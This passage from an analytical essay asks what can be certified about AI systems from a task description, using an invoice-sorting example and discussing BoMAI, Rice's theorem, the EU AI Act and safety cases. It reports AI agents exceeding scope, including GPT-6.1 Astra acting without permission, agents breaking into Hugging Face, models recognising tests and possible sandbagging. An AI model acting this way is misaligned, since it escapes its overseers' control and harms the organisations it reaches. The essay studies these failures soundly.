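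Their solution is to have BoMAI give less initial weight to models that use a lot of memory during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, five extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of 100,000. A model that tracks only the room can work out what happened outside after the episode, when memory use isn't penalised, but a model in which outside events affect the current reward has to track them during the episode.

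A world-model is *benign* if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\bigl(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}\bigr) = 1.$$

For any probability below 1, a harsh enough penalty therefore makes BoMAI unambitious in the long run with at least that probability. The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes this takes. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and to do so long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there, but their argument for this is informal.

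### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, so the algorithm needs far too much computation to run. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that information can't leave the room while the door is shut. The least certain assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible for a model that simulates the outside world in detail, but less clear for one that uses a crude rule, such as "a certain phrase on the screen leads to a high reward", which may need very little memory.

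Cohen and colleagues looked for supporting evidence in a public ranking of learning programs and found that the better ones used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model but doesn't test the assumption about accurate models.

A harsher penalty may also make BoMAI rely on the mentor for longer. In the longer version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often BoMAI consults the mentor, and this bound rises as the starting weight of the true model falls. If the true model needs more memory than competing models, a smaller, safer $\beta$ lowers that weight and so raises the bound.

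Even an unambitious BoMAI can affect the outside world. If it is asked about cancer, for example, people will want to use the answer after the door opens. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which may not be correct, and a treatment based on a convincing mistake could hurt people. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking it in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They consider a possible threat to the operator more serious, since BoMAI has no incentive to avoid causing damage outside. But they argue that it could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could choose not to act after leaving. This works if the operator recognises the threat, but they may not notice that a harmless-looking instruction is dangerous.

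The room alone does not make other planners safe. If somebody replaced BoMAI with a trained network whose objective included future episodes, the network would have an incentive to influence the operator's life outside the room, even with the same door, screen and reward rules.

### What each result secures

The results require different knowledge in advance, and they cover very different classes of solver.

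| Result | What people must know in advance | Solvers it covers | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed interface | All channels out of the system, and how the world reacts to them | All solvers | Bounded means, and bounded effects if the reactions stay within known limits |
| Missing path in a causal diagram (Everitt and colleagues) | All causal links between the decision and the score | All solvers, for the lack of benefit; optimal policies, for the lack of incentive | No gain from changing a particular variable, though side effects remain |
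| More options on one side (Turner and colleagues) | Which states the system can reach | Optimal policies, for most rewards | No bound; a reason to expect that the solver keeps its options open |
| Retargetability (Turner and Tadepalli) | How the solver's choices change with its parameters | Retargetable solvers, for most parameter settings | No bound; the same warning without assuming optimality |
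| BoMAI (Cohen and colleagues) | The room, the reward rules, the algorithm and its assumptions | One algorithm, after an unknown number of episodes | No reason to seek power outside the room |

Only the closed interface limits the means any solver can use without anyone having to know how the solver works. It removes options, which is practical for a heater switch or a simulated game but much harder for a system whose value lies in its advice. The diagrams and BoMAI allow more options but limit the solver's reasons for using them, so both approaches require some knowledge of what the solver is trying to achieve.

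None of these results bounds effort. BoMAI, for example, may use the whole episode to make a high reward slightly more likely.

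## What can be certified from a task description without inspecting the trained policy?

People who buy or regulate AI systems rarely have as much information as a proof about a sealed room requires. They may know only what a product is for, such as "sort incoming invoices by supplier". A buyer may expect this product to stop once the invoices are in order, do nothing except file documents, and change nothing outside the accounts folders. Whether the buyer can justify these expectations about effort, means and effects depends on what else the buyer knows.

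### Three ways to sort invoices

Imagine a company that receives 1,000 invoices a month from 200 suppliers and is comparing three systems.

A fixed script reads the tax number on each invoice, looks it up in a list and moves the file to that supplier's folder. It runs under an account that can only move files within one directory. A neural network classifier trained on past invoices receives a scan and returns one of 201 labels (200 suppliers and "unknown"). A small separate program then files the invoice under that label. The third system, an agent built on a general language model, can send and receive email and run commands on an office computer with an internet connection.

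The description alone doesn't justify any of the buyer's expectations for these systems. A system that succeeds will have sorted the invoices by supplier, but the agent could also write to suppliers for clearer copies and still succeed. The job also has no stated end, because the description covers "incoming" invoices.

Knowing the interface adds a lot to what can be certified about the script and the classifier, but very little for the agent. The table shows what it adds and gives examples of claims that still need evidence about the policy, such as its code or test results.

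| System | Limit | Follows from the description plus the interface | Needs evidence about the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Effort | Nothing, unless the computer stops it after a set time | It handles each file once and then exits |
| | Means | It can only move files within one directory | It chooses the folder by tax number |
| | Effects | No invoice leaves the directory | No invoice lands in the wrong folder |
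| Classifier | Effort | Nothing | It makes a single pass over each scan |
| | Means | It can only return one of 201 labels | It chooses the label from the supplier's name |
| | Effects | Every invoice lands in one of 201 folders | About 1% land in the wrong one |
| Agent | Effort | Nothing | It stops checking once the invoices are in order |
| | Means | It can do only what its account allows, plus whatever people do at its request | It doesn't email suppliers or install software |
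| | Effects | Almost nothing | It leaves everything except the invoice folders alone |

Even the script's interface needs careful checking. If two suppliers each send a file called "invoice.pdf" and the script can't match either, it moves both to the same folder, where the second may overwrite the first. The company can therefore promise that no invoice will disappear only after somebody has checked that the account can't overwrite files. It can more easily promise that the script will stop, because the script is about twenty lines long and an engineer can read it.

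The classifier's effort is harder to place in the table. The closed list of labels doesn't limit the classifier's computation, but a network that makes one pass over each scan does a fixed amount per scan, whatever values training gave its parameters. To certify that limit, the company needs to know the network's design, but doesn't need to inspect what the network has learned.

The effects also depend on what happens after filing. A wrong label wastes a clerk's time if the clerk checks the folders before paying anyone, but it sends money to the wrong company if accounting software pays whichever supplier's folder the invoice is in. With an average invoice of £400, the company could misdirect at most £400,000 a month, and this limit holds for every classifier with the same list of labels. To promise a limit closer to £4,000, the company would need evidence that this classifier mislabels about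 1% of invoices and that its mistakes aren't concentrated on the large ones.

### When a certificate is sound

A *certificate*, in this discussion, is a claim about a system together with the information that is supposed to justify it. Write $S(D)$ for the set of all solvers that fit a description $D$. A certificate that infers a claim $K$ from $D$ is *sound* only if

$$K(s) \text{ is true for every solver } s \text{ in } S(D).$$

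Certifying that a system is bounded from its task description alone requires the every-solver reading of "bounded", in which every system that fits the description must be bounded. A single counterexample is therefore enough to defeat the certification. For example, a script and an agent can both fit the description "sort incoming invoices by supplier", but the agent might write to a supplier, so the description doesn't establish that the system won't contact anyone. A company that inferred this from the description and happened to own the script would be right only by luck, because it would have concluded the same about the agent.

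More information makes the set smaller. If $I$ describes the interface and $E$ is evidence about the policy, then

$$S(D, I, E) \subseteq S(D, I) \subseteq S(D).$$

True information narrows the set of possibilities, and a claim that holds for every member of a set also holds for every member of a subset, so it can add to what we can certify but never reduce it. But a certificate can be invalid if it relies on false information. In the security exercises where Anthropic's models reached real organisations, the stated interface had no internet connection but the real one did, so anyone who had certified the models' effects from the stated interface would have been wrong.

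Adding the limit to the description, as in "sort incoming invoices by supplier and do nothing else", doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. Every solver that fits this description does nothing else, but the buyer still has to find out whether the agent fits it, which is the original question. The extra words may make the agent less likely to exceed its job, as AISI's clearer statement of the scope did with GPT-6 Astra.

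### Equal scores and different behaviour

Test scores are common evidence about a policy, but more solvers can achieve a given score than one might expect. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on examples held out from training. They trained groups of models that differed only in details such as the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. They then tested these models on unfamiliar kinds of data.

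D'Amour and colleagues found that models with almost the same score on ordinary test data could behave quite differently on new kinds of data. For example, networks that graded eye photographs from familiar cameras about equally well differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from their training data. The same problem appeared in several other fields, including language processing and predicting patients' risks from health records.

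The same could easily happen with invoices. Suppose two classifiers each label 99% of last year's invoices correctly, so the company can't choose between them by their scores. One has learned to read the supplier's name and the other to recognise its logo. If a supplier that sends 8% of the invoices changes its logo, the second classifier's accuracy could fall to about 91%, while the first's would stay the same.

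Both classifiers still return one of the 201 labels, so the closed interface limits how much their difference can matter. Two agents with the same test score could differ in much more serious ways. If neither can read an invoice, one might put it in the "unknown" folder while the other searches the supplier's website and writes to the supplier's staff.

Underspecification strengthens the case against relying on task descriptions. Even someone who knows a model's training data, code and test score may be unable to tell how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs, because that behavior can depend on the random seed used in training. A task description contains far less information and doesn't include the seed.

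### What Rice's theorem rules out

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits how much of this uncertainty a checker can remove by analysing the system's complete code. The theorem concerns *semantic* properties, which depend on a program's behaviour and not on how its code is written. If some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

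Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an email. Take any program $P$ and write a new program that first runs $P$ with its outputs switched off, then sends an email if $P$ finishes. The checker's answer about the new program would reveal whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can answer this question for every program, so the checker can't exist.

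The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't show that nobody can verify an AI system, though people sometimes cite it as proof of that. An engineer can still prove that a particular twenty-line script never sends email. A tool could also approve only programs that contain no email command and can't start other programs. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve one that sends email.

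The theorem also doesn't cover running time, which depends on how a program works as well as on its outputs. Time limits are easy to check, since anyone can find out whether the script finishes a particular invoice within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

The theorem does not apply to closed interfaces, because they make the property the same for every program. If a filter lets through only the 201 labels, no program behind it can send an email through that channel, so the checker can give the same answer for all programs without inspecting any of them.

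The theorem also assumes that programs have no fixed limit on their memory, but every real computer has one. A computer that receives no new input either stops or eventually returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, someone could therefore work out everything it will do. The classifier is even simpler because it makes one pass over an image of fixed size, and there are only finitely many such images.

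In practice, there are far too many possible states to check. A black-and-white scan of 1,000 by 1,400 dots has $2^{1{,}400{,}000}$ possible versions, a number with more than 421,000 digits. Even a text field with 20 letters or digits has $36^{20}$ possible values, about $1.3 \times 10^{31}$. Checking a billion per second would take over 400 trillion years. It is also unclear which of the agent's states to count, since the agent can store files on other computers and wait for people to reply.

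### What inspection adds

Since nobody can check every case, inspectors test a sample or look inside the system for something they expect to find. Either method can distinguish between systems that fit the same task description.

Suppose the company tests the classifier on $n$ invoices and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is $p$ and the invoices are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ is larger than about $3/n$. After 3,000 invoices without a mistake, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 0.1%, or 12 of the 12,000 invoices it receives in a year. This is probably good enough for filing. If the company worried that the agent might wipe a disk, it might want a rate below one in a million, and showing that with the same confidence would take about three million runs without an accident.

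The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for agents that work for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one such model revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It says that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, and that a test is most useful when its tasks match the variety and length of real ones. This approach is sensible, but some of the best tests can then be built only after something has gone wrong.

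A capable model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Some agents in AISI's exercises noticed signs of a simulation. In a hypothetical safety analysis, Anthropic considers a case where developers can't rule out that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much in that case.

Looking inside the system avoids some of these problems. An engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on logos can cover the logo on a few scans and see whether the label changes. This might reveal in an afternoon what 3,000 ordinary tests had missed, but only because the engineer thought of logos. The same check would not show whether the classifier relies on the colour of the paper.

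Probes, such as those in the Sokoban experiments, have the same limitation. A probe that could detect when the invoice agent is about to email a supplier wouldn't detect a plan to schedule a program that keeps sorting after the agent has finished.

Evidence about a policy also goes out of date when the policy changes. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on "scope authorization". GPT-6.1 would push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. If OpenAI had released it, a company selling an invoice agent could have switched to it without changing the product description.

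### Whether safety belongs to the model

Even if the company knew everything about the agent's neural network, it still wouldn't know whether the agent's command line could reach the payroll files. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general form of this argument in their 2024 newsletter essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the model. For example, a request for a supplier's bank details is routine from a customer's accounts department but may be fraud from a stranger, and a model that sees only the text can't tell which it is.

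*AI Safety Is a Category Error*, an essay by a software engineer, describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog" and argues that fears about that system are misplaced, however intelligent the model inside it is. This is correct if the two labels are the only outputs and nothing dangerous depends on them. But the limit comes from the interface, not from the task of identifying hot dogs, so the example doesn't support the view that boundedness belongs to the task.

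The argument is also a problem for people who want to certify a model once and use it anywhere. If safety depends on what surrounds the model, a good report on the model can't guarantee the safety of every product that contains it. But safety also depends on the model itself, since AISI found that different models behaved very differently with the same open connection.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or in how people use it. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either level are unhelpful. The disagreement is partly about what "property" means. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we usually can't establish a product's safety from facts about its model alone, and Cullen is right that changing the model can make the product safer.

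A few claims require knowing only the task or only the system. If a task accepts only answers from a closed list of 201 labels, that limits every model used for it. A model that can't write working code won't write its own attack software through any command line, although it might still run somebody else's. Most of what the company wants to know about its invoice agent depends on both the task and the system, because the task lets the agent send email and the company wants to know which emails it will send.

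AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, written after agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, observes that AI safety researchers mostly blamed the models' alignment, while security professionals blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions. It argues that alignment alone isn't enough to prevent such incidents, and that known control methods would have stopped this one, but controlling more capable agents will need further research. So even people who put most of the responsibility on the surrounding system don't assume that today's interfaces will contain every future solver.

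### How the EU AI Act uses intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act applies different rules to tasks and to models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

The strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, or are such products themselves. The others have uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) set out how to apply these categories. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act.

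A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider (broadly, the company that develops it or puts it on the market) intends for it, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents count as evidence of this purpose. Under the draft, intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls within the Annex III list. Adding a human supervisor doesn't remove a system from the list.

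Annex III doesn't list invoice sorting, so none of the three systems in the example is high-risk under it. Sorting school applications is a closer case, because the list covers admissions. Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system if the system performs a *narrow procedural task* or meets one of three other conditions, such as preparing material for a later assessment. The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate, for example, their behaviour or reliability.

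The European Commission gives the example of a system that sorts applications by the school year applied for, which is a narrow procedural task if the system doesn't judge the applicants. A system that handles visa files can also scan documents, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. It probably loses the exemption if it ranks documents or labels them as more or less useful, because that may influence the decision.

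In these examples, the test depends on the system's output as well as its description. This makes it better than a test based on a job title, because "organise the visa files" could describe either filing or ranking. But the test still concerns what the provider intends the system to do. The provider first assesses whether it can use the exemption, under the supervision of national authorities.

Suppose a provider offers a script, a classifier and an agent, each for sorting school applications by year. The script may not count as an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs. The classifier could qualify for the exemption. It is less clear how the draft would treat the agent. One passage denies the exemption to any system that forms part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". A narrower passage covers linked agents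 or components that together serve a high-risk purpose. The form of the system can therefore affect its classification, but neither passage makes the classification depend on what the agent could do with an email account.

If a provider's documents present a general system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. This applies particularly when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A provider therefore can't make a general agent legally narrow by calling it an invoice sorter in one document.

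All this determines which legal duties apply, a more modest aim than certifying that a system is bounded. According to the European Commission, an exempt system counts as not posing a significant risk, even though some risks may remain, and needs no separate assessment of its dangers. This approach is reasonable because regulators couldn't inspect every program that sorts documents, and companies need to know their duties before they release a product. But a buyer who took the exemption as evidence that an agent will only sort documents would be making the same unsound inference as before.

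Amendments to the EU AI Act in 2026 changed its timetable more than its approach. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July. It delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for products. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* says that the Act's core requirements are unchanged, although the Omnibus added bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

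For high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive, the rules generally apply only if somebody significantly changes their design afterwards. A provider might replace the model inside a product but keep the product's purpose the same. The new solver could behave quite differently from the old one, yet the rules may cover it only if the replacement counts as a significant change.

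### Rules based on a model's capabilities

The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply whatever task a customer later chooses. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers of models with *systemic risk* have further duties, including testing the models and reducing risks. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this category if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

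Training computation is easier to measure than capability, and it gives regulators a threshold that doesn't depend on the developer's description of the product. But it isn't evidence about a particular policy, because two models trained with equal computation may differ greatly in how often they leave their assigned scope. AI as Normal Technology criticised the search for such thresholds on the grounds that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing one.

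Some developers organise their own rules in the same way. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses systemic risk for the models it releases and for some internal uses where the risk comes from evading oversight. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory US national safety rules that are also "capability-based".

In Europe, an invoice agent could fall under both parts of the Act. The product would avoid high-risk status because of its purpose, while the model inside it might be subject to requirements because of its capabilities. The company would learn little from either classification about the connection between the two, here an email account and a command line, even though that connection matters most for many of the company's practical questions.

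### Operating conditions for automated vehicles

Engineers who build automated vehicles state the conditions in which the vehicle should work. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, calls these conditions the *operational design domain*. A manufacturer might specify motorways, daylight, dry weather and speeds below 60 km/h. If the vehicle leaves these conditions, either a person must take over or the vehicle must stop safely by itself, depending on its level of automation.

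An operational design domain mainly restricts the situations a system faces, while a closed interface restricts what it can output. The domain alone doesn't certify the system, since a careful driver and a reckless one could both drive on a dry motorway in daylight. But it makes evidence about a vehicle easier to interpret. If the manufacturer has tested the vehicle thoroughly in those conditions and it operates only there, underspecification is less likely to cause unexpected behaviour.

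The company could similarly restrict its classifier to one-page invoices in English from the 200 listed suppliers and send everything else to a clerk. That would exclude many unfamiliar cases, but not all. An invoice with a new logo would still fit the stated conditions, just as a motorway may have an unfamiliar kind of roadworks. The system that checks the conditions can also make mistakes, such as treating a forged invoice as one from a listed supplier.

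This approach is much harder to apply to the agent, because its actions determine much of what it sees next. It may start with an ordinary invoice, open a link and arrive at a website that no tester had considered. A car can also drive out of its domain, but a map can mark where the permitted roads end. Nobody has a comparable map of the situations an agent can reach through email and a command line. The company could limit the agent to one directory and a fixed list of correspondents, but this would remove some of the reasons for buying it.

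### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It combines information about the system, its surroundings and its intended use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The developer gives evidence for each specific claim, so that a reviewer can see which claims depend on which evidence.

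*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer may argue that the system is completely unable to cause one, that control measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems it has reason to trust.

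A task description alone could not support an argument from control, trustworthiness or inability, though it would help define which situations the argument has to cover. An argument from control depends on both the safeguards around the model and the model's ability to get past them. An argument from trustworthiness requires evidence about the policy. Even an argument from inability usually requires tests of the model, unless the interface is narrow enough to make any model harmless.

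OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI systems harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power stations.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed measures. Developers would avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks and track how often models recognise that they are in a test. They would also use versions of the model in training to try to break out of their own *sandboxes*, the closed computing environments in which models train. A monitoring system would alert a person and automatically pause the run if an agent began to do something dangerous.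 These measures cover both the policy and its connection to the world. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't establish that a model will be safe in a customer's invoice system.

By November, OpenAI had started to use safety cases itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI evaluates both models and safeguards at every stage, from research to public release. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gets wider access to real systems, OpenAI needs stronger evidence about its behaviour. The company had learned from the Hugging Face break-in not to rely on sandboxes alone. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and a developer that writes its own safety case has some of the same reasons to be generous as a provider that assesses its own exemption.

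A safety case for the invoice agent might claim that the agent can't pay anyone, because its account has no access to the bank and a clerk approves every payment. The evidence would include the account's permissions and a check that the clerk actually reads the invoices. The safety case might also claim that the agent contacts outsiders without permission in fewer than 0.1% of jobs. Supporting that claim would take about 3,000 realistic test jobs with no such messages. If the company later replaced the model, the bank would still refuse the agent access, but the company would have to run the 3,000 jobs again.
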